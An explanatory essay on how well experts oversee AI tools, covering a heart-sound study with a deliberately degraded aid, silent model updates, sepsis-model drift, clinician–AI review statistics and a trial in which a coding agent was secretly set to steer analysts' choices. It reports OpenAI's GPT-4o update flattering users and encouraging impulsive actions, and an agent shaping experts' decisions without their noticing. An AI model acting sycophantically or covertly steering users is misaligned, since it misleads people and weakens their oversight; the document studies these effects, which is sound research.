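In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice a much larger decline. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from software. The researchers told them the software had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

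Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. A random half classified each sound before seeing the tool's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Those first answers did not become significantly less accurate across the blocks, so harder sounds or tired listeners can't explain the decline. In each of the last three blocks, participants were less accurate with the tool than this group was before seeing its advice.

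Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants answered correctly only when they rejected the recommendation, which they did more than half the time. Yet only six of the 48 (12.5%) said afterwards, without prompting, that the tool had become less reliable, and only 18 (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Many people must have rejected several wrong recommendations without concluding that the tool had failed. Anyone who had realized that every recommendation was wrong could have scored 100% in that block by always choosing the opposite answer.

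### Why participants doubted themselves

The procedure had no step that told participants which answers were right, so the main sign of a fault was that the tool disagreed with them. Disagreement is a weak signal. If a listener is right in a share h of cases on her own, the tool is right in a share a, and their errors are independent, then on a yes-or-no question they disagree in a share

h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a.

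For a listener who is right 80% of the time, an assumed figure, the four blocks would look like this:

| Block | Tool's accuracy | Tool's false alarms | Tool's missed abnormalities | Expected disagreements in ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The tool made four times as many errors in the second block as in the first, but on average this would add fewer than two disagreements between her and the tool. Even in the first block, when the tool was working well, she would have about a one-in-four chance of disagreeing with it at least four times. By the fourth block the change is easy to notice, but she still has to decide whether the tool or her own hearing is at fault.

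Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence before seeing the advice declined even though accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues found that this confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the tool didn't drop significantly until the fourth. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to question their own judgment instead of the tool's. Over the whole experiment, trust and confidence after seeing the advice both fell from about 3.4 to 3.0 on five-point scales. Participants rated their confidence on every sound but their trust only twice per block, which may have made an early fall in confidence easier to detect.

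The researchers had expected people who judged first to resist bad advice better, because they would have to examine the evidence. In the last block, those participants scored 52.08%, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Judging first didn't help, but the evidence that it did harm is weaker. The effect of the order varied significantly across the four blocks. But each group had only 24 people, and a rough margin of error for the gap in the last block runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it.

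This result seems to conflict with the radiography experiment by Rainey and colleagues, in which people answered first and mostly kept their answers. But those participants each saw at most three examinations. People who answered first in the heart-sound experiment had much more reason to lose confidence, because they repeatedly saw the tool give a different answer.

### What could 11 experienced physicians reveal?

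The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Schlicker and colleagues report that work experience did not affect the results, and their conclusions stayed the same after they adjusted for it.

The heart-sound experiment had only 11 people in its senior group, so it could reliably detect only a large effect of experience. Scores in the last block had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With that much variation, a comparison of 11 people with the other 37 would have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of about 24 points, but would probably miss an advantage of 10 points. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists beat the inexperienced ones by almost 26 points when the suggestion was wrong. The heart-sound experiment therefore gives some evidence against a benefit that large, but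 a moderate benefit remains quite possible. Only 11% of the sample worked in cardiology, so some of the experienced physicians may have had little recent practice at this task.

Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results, which might have shown them that the tool was wrong. The decline was abrupt, which should make it easier to notice than a slow one, but participants had only ten cases to learn how the tool normally behaved. A cardiologist who had used it for a year would have a better basis for comparison, though she might also have stopped checking its output.

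People can partly adapt after a tool gets worse. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from an experiment in which a chess aid got worse partway through. Users' performance fell sharply, then partly recovered within the next ten trials. The heart-sound software kept getting worse, so its users had no stable period in which to adjust.

### How tools change without notice

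Outside the laboratory, a tool's provider can change it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. The provider may retrain or compress the model, or change only the standing instructions, the safety filters, or the rules for routing requests between models.

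All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered version names that identify a particular release. Only two published a central list showing which release each general name referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while releasing several versions of the model under it. No provider published enough for an outsider to verify that the model people were using was the one in its safety evaluations. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that when the model behind a name changes, an old audit result no longer describes the model in use, and nothing in the result shows that it is out of date. A professional's experience with the tool can become outdated in the same way.

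*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to check whether an AI service has changed. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, so a lasting shift in those probabilities for an identical request suggests a change in the service. The researchers sent short requests every hour for more than four months to 189 services from ten providers, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They had no record of actual changes to check their results against, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show that the answers got worse.

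A tool's performance can also change while its own software stays the same, because hospitals replace scanners and update the programs that produce the images. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models that diagnose breast cancer from ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness, and found that some performed well after an update to the imaging software while others generalised poorly. The tools themselves change too. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis by Li and colleagues in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

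Drift isn't inevitable. Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this figure comes from several fields and isn't an estimate of how many medical tools will get worse.

### One sepsis model in many hospitals

Patients differ between hospitals as well as over time, and a clinician who works in only one hospital can't see how this affects a tool. In 2018 the American software company Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers judge such a model by how often it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Epic reported 76% to 83%, but researchers who tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations in Michigan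 found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The two figures differ partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and didn't credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A late alert might have looked like a success to the doctor because it agreed with what they already suspected.

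*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the same model gave results from 47% to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

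Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems. The new version scored 82% to 92% and the old one 65% to 84%. The University of Michigan would have to set the new version's alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have to set it at 37. A doctor who moved between these two health systems would have to relearn what a score of 30 means. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

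### A decline too small for one clinician to see

The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days, and uses the scores to classify patients as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to each year's records from 2016 to 2020. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this drift added 18,288 false positives. They found no significant drift before the COVID-19 pandemic.

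By the formula at the start of this section, a clinician would need to follow about 540 high-risk patients for 90 days each to detect a drop of that size. If she saw 100 such patients a year, that would take more than five years.

She might also misread what she found. Over the same period, the share of all patients who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, almost the same proportional drop. The formula still placed about 48% of the patients who went into hospital or died in its top tenth, so it ranked people about as well as before. But the veterans it flagged were less likely to go into hospital or die than before, so a high score no longer meant the same risk.

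### When people did notice

Staff do notice changes they can see without checking whether each output is correct. Early in the pandemic, nurses at the University of Michigan complained that Epic's sepsis model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. In the third week after each health system's first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 43% more alerts a day than three weeks before it, despite having 35% fewer patients. The nurses were right about the volume, but nobody measured accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

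Programmers noticed when Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a standing instruction to keep messages short. Anthropic had tested that instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It found a 3% drop on one measure only when it ran a broader set of tests after the complaints. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the faults, but at first it had trouble telling those reports from ordinary complaints.

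A company with a huge number of users will hear about a fault even if few of them notice it, but a small clinic can't count on that. If five doctors at a clinic each independently had the same 12.5% chance of noticing as the participants in the heart-sound experiment, the chance that none of them noticed would be about 51%.

Users of the same tool may also experience a fault quite differently. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests to the wrong servers. The error affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

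Experts can notice a problem even before a release. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to confirm this, and it released the update anyway.

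OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided within two days that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It hadn't announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A therapist or teacher who used ChatGPT that weekend would have had to notice the change from the replies alone.

OpenAI's testers were specialists in how its models should behave, and they spent a lot of time with each new model before its release. A doctor or lawyer rarely has either advantage. Even the testers didn't identify the fault as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But they noticed something that the company's measurements had missed, and OpenAI later said it was wrong to override them. It promised to block future releases based on such impressions, even when the measurements are good. Its account doesn't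 include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. The company would need to know that to judge how much weight to give their unease.

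## When does an expert's review improve on the tool alone?

Researchers have measured how often doctors who review a tool's outputs one at a time overrule it when it is right and when it is wrong. Some of these studies also show how well the tool would have done without a reviewer.

### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Recall that review raises accuracy only if e × d > (1 − e) × f, where e is the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and f the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. This condition for useful review comes from adding the errors she leaves to those she introduces, which gives an error rate after review of

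e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f.

A reviewer who corrects half of a tool's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs would have these results with four different tools:

| Tool's error rate | Error rate after her review | Most correct outputs she could spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 2.96% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.48% | 0.5% |

She removes almost a third of the errors of the worst tool but more than doubles those of the best. Her skill is the same in every row. The better tools simply give her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Rearranging the condition shows how discriminating she has to be:

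d / f > (1 − e) / e.

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and with a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, more than 49 times as likely. This reviewer is 25 times as likely, so she helps only with tools that are wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. A better tool's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower d.

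A reliability map can help an expert because the condition applies separately to each kind of case. The head-scan tool is wrong on 3% of ordinary scans and 30% of postoperative ones. In a hospital where one scan in ten is postoperative, it is wrong on 5.7% of scans without review. If the expert reviews every scan, the error rate falls to 4.7%. If she reviews only the postoperative scans, it falls to 4.3%, and she reviews 90% fewer scans.

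The condition can also take account of how much harm different errors do. If C is the average harm of the errors she corrects and K the average harm of those she introduces, review is worthwhile when

e × d × C > (1 − e) × f × K.

In 10,000 outputs from the tool with a 2% error rate, she corrects 100 errors and introduces 196. If the errors she corrects are missed bleeds and those she introduces are false alarms, her review is worth having as long as a missed bleed does at least about twice as much harm as a false alarm. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from radiologists' treatment recommendations that the typical radiologist treats a missed finding as exactly twice as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, the harm she prevents would barely outweigh the harm she causes. A reviewer who reliably stops the few errors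 that would kill someone could be worth having even if she makes overall accuracy much worse, but she could also do grave harm by overruling a correct warning.

### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments gave 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the paper expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g.

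People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.39). The result depended heavily on which was better:

- If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- If the AI was better than people, the combination fell short of the AI, by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that gave the same kind of participants two different tasks, with the same screen and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better if they had accepted all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when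 to trust themselves over the AI.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, but gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results also varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular hospital or law firm.

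Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. They had AI agents find and read the papers and extract the results, and 420 papers met their criteria. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The shortfall comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, but it remains statistically significant. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

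These averages may not show the limit of what people can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants in the typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and never learned which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 gave such feedback. When participants had explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the margin of error included zero. No study had directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

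The objection has less force for professionals who, like most of these participants, seldom learn which answers were right.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and linked the gain to asking the model for more, checking it for errors and relying on it to the right degree. Reviewers therefore don't always fall short, even though they do on average, but an organisation can't assume that its own reviewers are among the exceptions.

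### Endoscopists who turned down good advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Early tumours are hard to see, even for specialists. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without software that highlights suspicious areas. They published enough detail to calculate e, d and f:

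| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 752 | 282 | 1,034 |
| Tool wrong (e) | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Tool's errors put right (d) | 36.6% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Tool's correct outputs rejected (f) | 18.6% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Final decision wrong | 25.3% | 26.2% | 25.5% |

The tool helped the endoscopists, who were wrong 31.3% of the time without it. But even with its help, they were wrong far more often than the tool alone. Given how many of the tool's errors they corrected, they could have rejected at most about 6% of its correct outputs before their review added more errors than it removed. They rejected three times that share.

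Roser and colleagues report that endoscopists disregarded the tool's correct advice in 16% of all decisions. They suggest that "blind trust" in the tool would have made about 16% more decisions correct, but this figure leaves out the 55 tool errors that the endoscopists corrected. With those errors included, accepting every output would have raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, which is still a large gain.

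The endoscopists rarely changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the tool's advice was correct. They did so in only 11 of the 165 decisions where they rejected correct advice. In the other 154, they had also been wrong without the tool. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to make this kind of change, but that finding deserves little weight because it compares five decisions by experts with six by non-experts. The table gives a more useful comparison, in which experts reviewed the tool's advice about as well as non-experts did.

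When the researchers asked the endoscopists why they had rejected the advice, many could say only that it "did not feel right". The videos can't fully reproduce a live examination, in which an endoscopist can move closer and look again. More than half of the videos showed cancerous or precancerous changes, a far higher proportion than in routine practice.

### Cardiologists and a tool that missed nothing

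Severe aortic stenosis is a dangerous narrowing of one of the heart's valves. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds both with and without software. An independent panel had found severe stenosis in 100 of them, and the software flagged all 100.

The software flagged every severe case, so a cardiologist who accepted every flag would have missed none. The five cardiologists caught 79.4% of severe cases without the software and 83.8% with it, a gain that could be due to chance. Even with the software, they overruled about one correct flag in six. Most of the cases they missed were of a subtype in which one of the usual measurements looks reassuring. They caught only 71.7% of those cases with the software, up from 66.4% without it.

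The cardiologists had some reason to be wary of the flags, because the software also flagged 18 of 50 patients with moderate stenosis. The study's overall measure counts both false alarms and misses, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect reader. The cardiologists scored 0.88 with the software's help, and by my calculation from the published counts, the flags alone would score 0.91. So the tool's overall lead was much smaller than its perfect record on severe cases suggests. The tool's maker sponsored the study. The panel judged severity from the ultrasound alone, so some of its diagnoses may have been wrong.

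Professionals may reject a tool's findings less often as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The decline could mean that radiologists stopped overruling correct flags or that they stopped catching false ones. It's impossible to tell which from the rejection rate alone, although the researchers found no change in patients' mortality.

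### Why good advice left radiologists no better off

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows how experts can take good advice into account and still not benefit. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. A panel of five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for a correct answer.

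The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history did help, bringing their estimates about 4% closer to the panel's. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the tool's output before they started, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs on new evidence. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 where the ideal is 1. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

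Giving good advice too little weight only reduces its benefit, but treating it as independent of her own reading can make a radiologist's judgment worse, because she may change her mind in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, she thinks one patient probably has it, and the AI puts the probability at 30%. That is well above the usual 10%, so it seems to support her. But she has already counted the shadow that worried her, and the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow. So she becomes more confident when she should become less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' way of reasoning pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

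This fits the pattern of gains and losses. AI advice helped when the AI's prediction gave high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and hurt when the prediction was uncertain. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure, but hurt those who were already confident that nothing was there. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in theory. Extra information can make a person's decisions worse on average if she ignores how much it overlaps with what she already knows, though it can't if she is perfectly rational.

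The researchers then calculated who should decide each case. The best arrangement usually gave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's estimate, and rarely to a radiologist who had. If a missed abnormality was considered harmful enough, radiologists took part in about half the cases, mainly those where the AI's estimate was uncertain. The researchers analyzed one abnormality at a time and used an image classifier from 2019. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the same would hold for generative AI.

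### Physicians with language models

Doctors can ask a language model for its reasons and argue with it, which might help them judge its advice better than a bare probability would. The first trials were disappointing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

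Later designs did better. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, had the clinician and the model assess each case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with the usual resources. The model alone scored 90%, but its lead over the two groups that used it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show that clinicians made the model's answers worse, and it gives no sign that they improved them.

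*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how 46 physicians handled disagreement with a model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

A supporting citation made physicians more willing to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right. They accepted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without. Both f and d fell, so whether the physicians ended up better off would depend on how often the model was wrong.

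The overall evidence is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for trials up to June 2025 and found only two that they could combine on diagnostic accuracy. The combined result was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. They also report that clinicians using a model did not always outperform the model alone.

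### Should experts review a tool that outperforms them?

These results have led some researchers to doubt that reviewing each output reduces risk at all. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, reviewed by doctors who diagnose 80% correctly on their own. It asks how often those doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

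An expert's review improves on the tool alone only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which can be hard to do. If a doctor always substitutes her own diagnosis for the tool's, the error rate is hers, 20%. If she corrects 40% of the tool's errors, she makes the results worse overall once she replaces more than 4.4% of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The endoscopists corrected a similar share of errors but rejected more than four times that percentage of correct outputs.

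The gap may also widen as tools improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that reviewers keep their skill only by doing the work themselves, and that better tools leave them less of it to do. If so, d and e fall together. The article doesn't measure how quickly this happens.

Defenders of review argue that experts have information about a case that the tool lacks. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since radiologists benefited from seeing the clinical history. The trials with written cases can't test it well, because the physician and the model were given the same description. In a clinic, the physician can also see that a patient is struggling to breathe, or learn that he stopped taking his tablets. But this advantage shrinks if the tool receives the same records, and the radiologists' results show that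 extra information isn't enough if the expert combines it badly with the tool's output.

Review can also have purposes other than accuracy. A patient may want someone who can explain a diagnosis, listen to an objection and answer for the decision. In-Mind considers these purposes important and criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating almost entirely on reducing risk. It also warns that a doctor who can't explain the tool's output, or has no power to change it, provides none of these benefits and may lead patients to trust the tool more than they should.

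The two sides disagree less about accountability than about how freely the accountable person should overrule the tool. A hospital could let a doctor explain every diagnosis and hear every objection, but ask her to name a reason before she rejects the tool's answer, such as a symptom missing from its data or a kind of case it handles badly. That might have stopped some of the endoscopists' rejections, since many of them couldn't name a reason. It could also stop some good rejections, because the neonatal nurses who recognised infections early couldn't at first say how they knew. No trial described here has tested such a rule.

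## Who makes the judgement calls when experts work with AI agents?

An AI agent gives its user far more to review than a tool that reads scans, which gives a radiologist one answer to accept or reject. Agents are systems, usually built on a language model, that plan the steps towards a given goal and carry them out with other software. Netflix, for example, has released an agent for causal analysis, the use of data to work out whether one thing caused another. According to InfoQ (2026), the user supplies the data and an analysis plan, and the agent estimates the effect, writes a report and suggests next steps.

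The user still frames the question and evaluates the results. *From More to Better* (2026), by data scientists from Netflix, Spotify, Microsoft and elsewhere, argues that AI is shifting their work from doing analyses to judging how credible the findings are. To do that, they need to know which choices an analysis depends on and who made each one.

### Choices inside a finished analysis

People who give an agent a goal also give it discretion over how to reach that goal. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an example from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at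 about the average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's margin for a correct result.

The lead researcher called the agent's choice "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A biologist who looked only at the final figures would have accepted them, but when the team traced the steps, they saw that the choice was plainly a mistake.

Other choices have no single right answer. In many-analyst studies, research teams that test the same hypothesis on the same data often reach conflicting conclusions because they make different reasonable choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found a similar spread of conclusions among AI analysts in about 5,000 runs on three datasets. Published papers seldom report all of these choices, so readers can't easily tell how much a result depends on them.

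Suppose a programme that advises farmers raises their harvests by 5% and their operating costs by 3%. Yield per hectare goes up by 5%, but yield per dollar spent goes up by only 1.9% (1.05 / 1.03 = 1.019). Both calculations are correct, but if the programme has to raise productivity by 3% to be worth its cost, it passes only if productivity is measured per hectare.

### An agent with a hidden leaning

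Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. Fifty practitioners of causal inference spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to expand a subsidised advisory service or end it. It had set a threshold of about 3% to 4% for the gain in productivity, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

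Each participant faced four analytical decisions and a final recommendation:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
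| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The choices could therefore determine whether the result was above or below the board's threshold.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers instructed it to make the best honest case for that option. They also told it not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

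On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been 50% if the agent had no influence. Participants chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could also affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The leanings on those four decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, because it had at most 50 recommendations for 16 possible combinations of leanings.

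### Did participants know they were following the agent?

Most participants never set their own view against the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper, on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even participants who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

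When participants had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent influenced them without their noticing, because people explaining a method normally give reasons for it without saying who suggested them. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately.

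Other results suggest more strongly that participants underestimated the agent's role. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance. Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people found the agent's arguments persuasive or simply went along with them.

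A human colleague who spoke first and argued well might have had a similar effect. The trial didn't test this, so it can't show that people defer more to an agent than to a person.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, but only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters more for the recommendation result, which a slightly different calculation could have moved across the usual threshold for significance, than for the 72-point effect, which is far too large to depend on such details.

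### Expertise helped with mistakes, but perhaps not with leanings

Experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. But the trial was poorly suited to detecting such effects. About 90% of the participants rated themselves proficient or expert, so only about five did not. The participants also knew the statistics but not the subject. An agricultural economist might have firm views about which measure of productivity suits a farming cooperative, and might have kept to them.

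Expertise did seem to protect people from submitting invalid work in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026). In it, 20 professionals with varying skill in data science used the same agent on a test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test.

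The two studies are compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid analysis from her training, but when the agent picks one of two sound methods, there is no error to alert her to the choice.

The agent may also have improved the analyses in the Anthropic trial. Of the 11 people who worked without it, six (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of analyses done with the agent. The median time was also longer without the agent, at 90 minutes against 65. However, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or approach. Because the group was so small, the true rate of serious flaws for such analysts could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the trial can't establish how much of it the agent caused.

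### What does deference mean when both options are defensible?

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that appropriate reliance has no clear meaning when neither option is wrong. For the same reason, comparing the errors reviewers correct with the correct answers they spoil can't show whether review helps in such cases.

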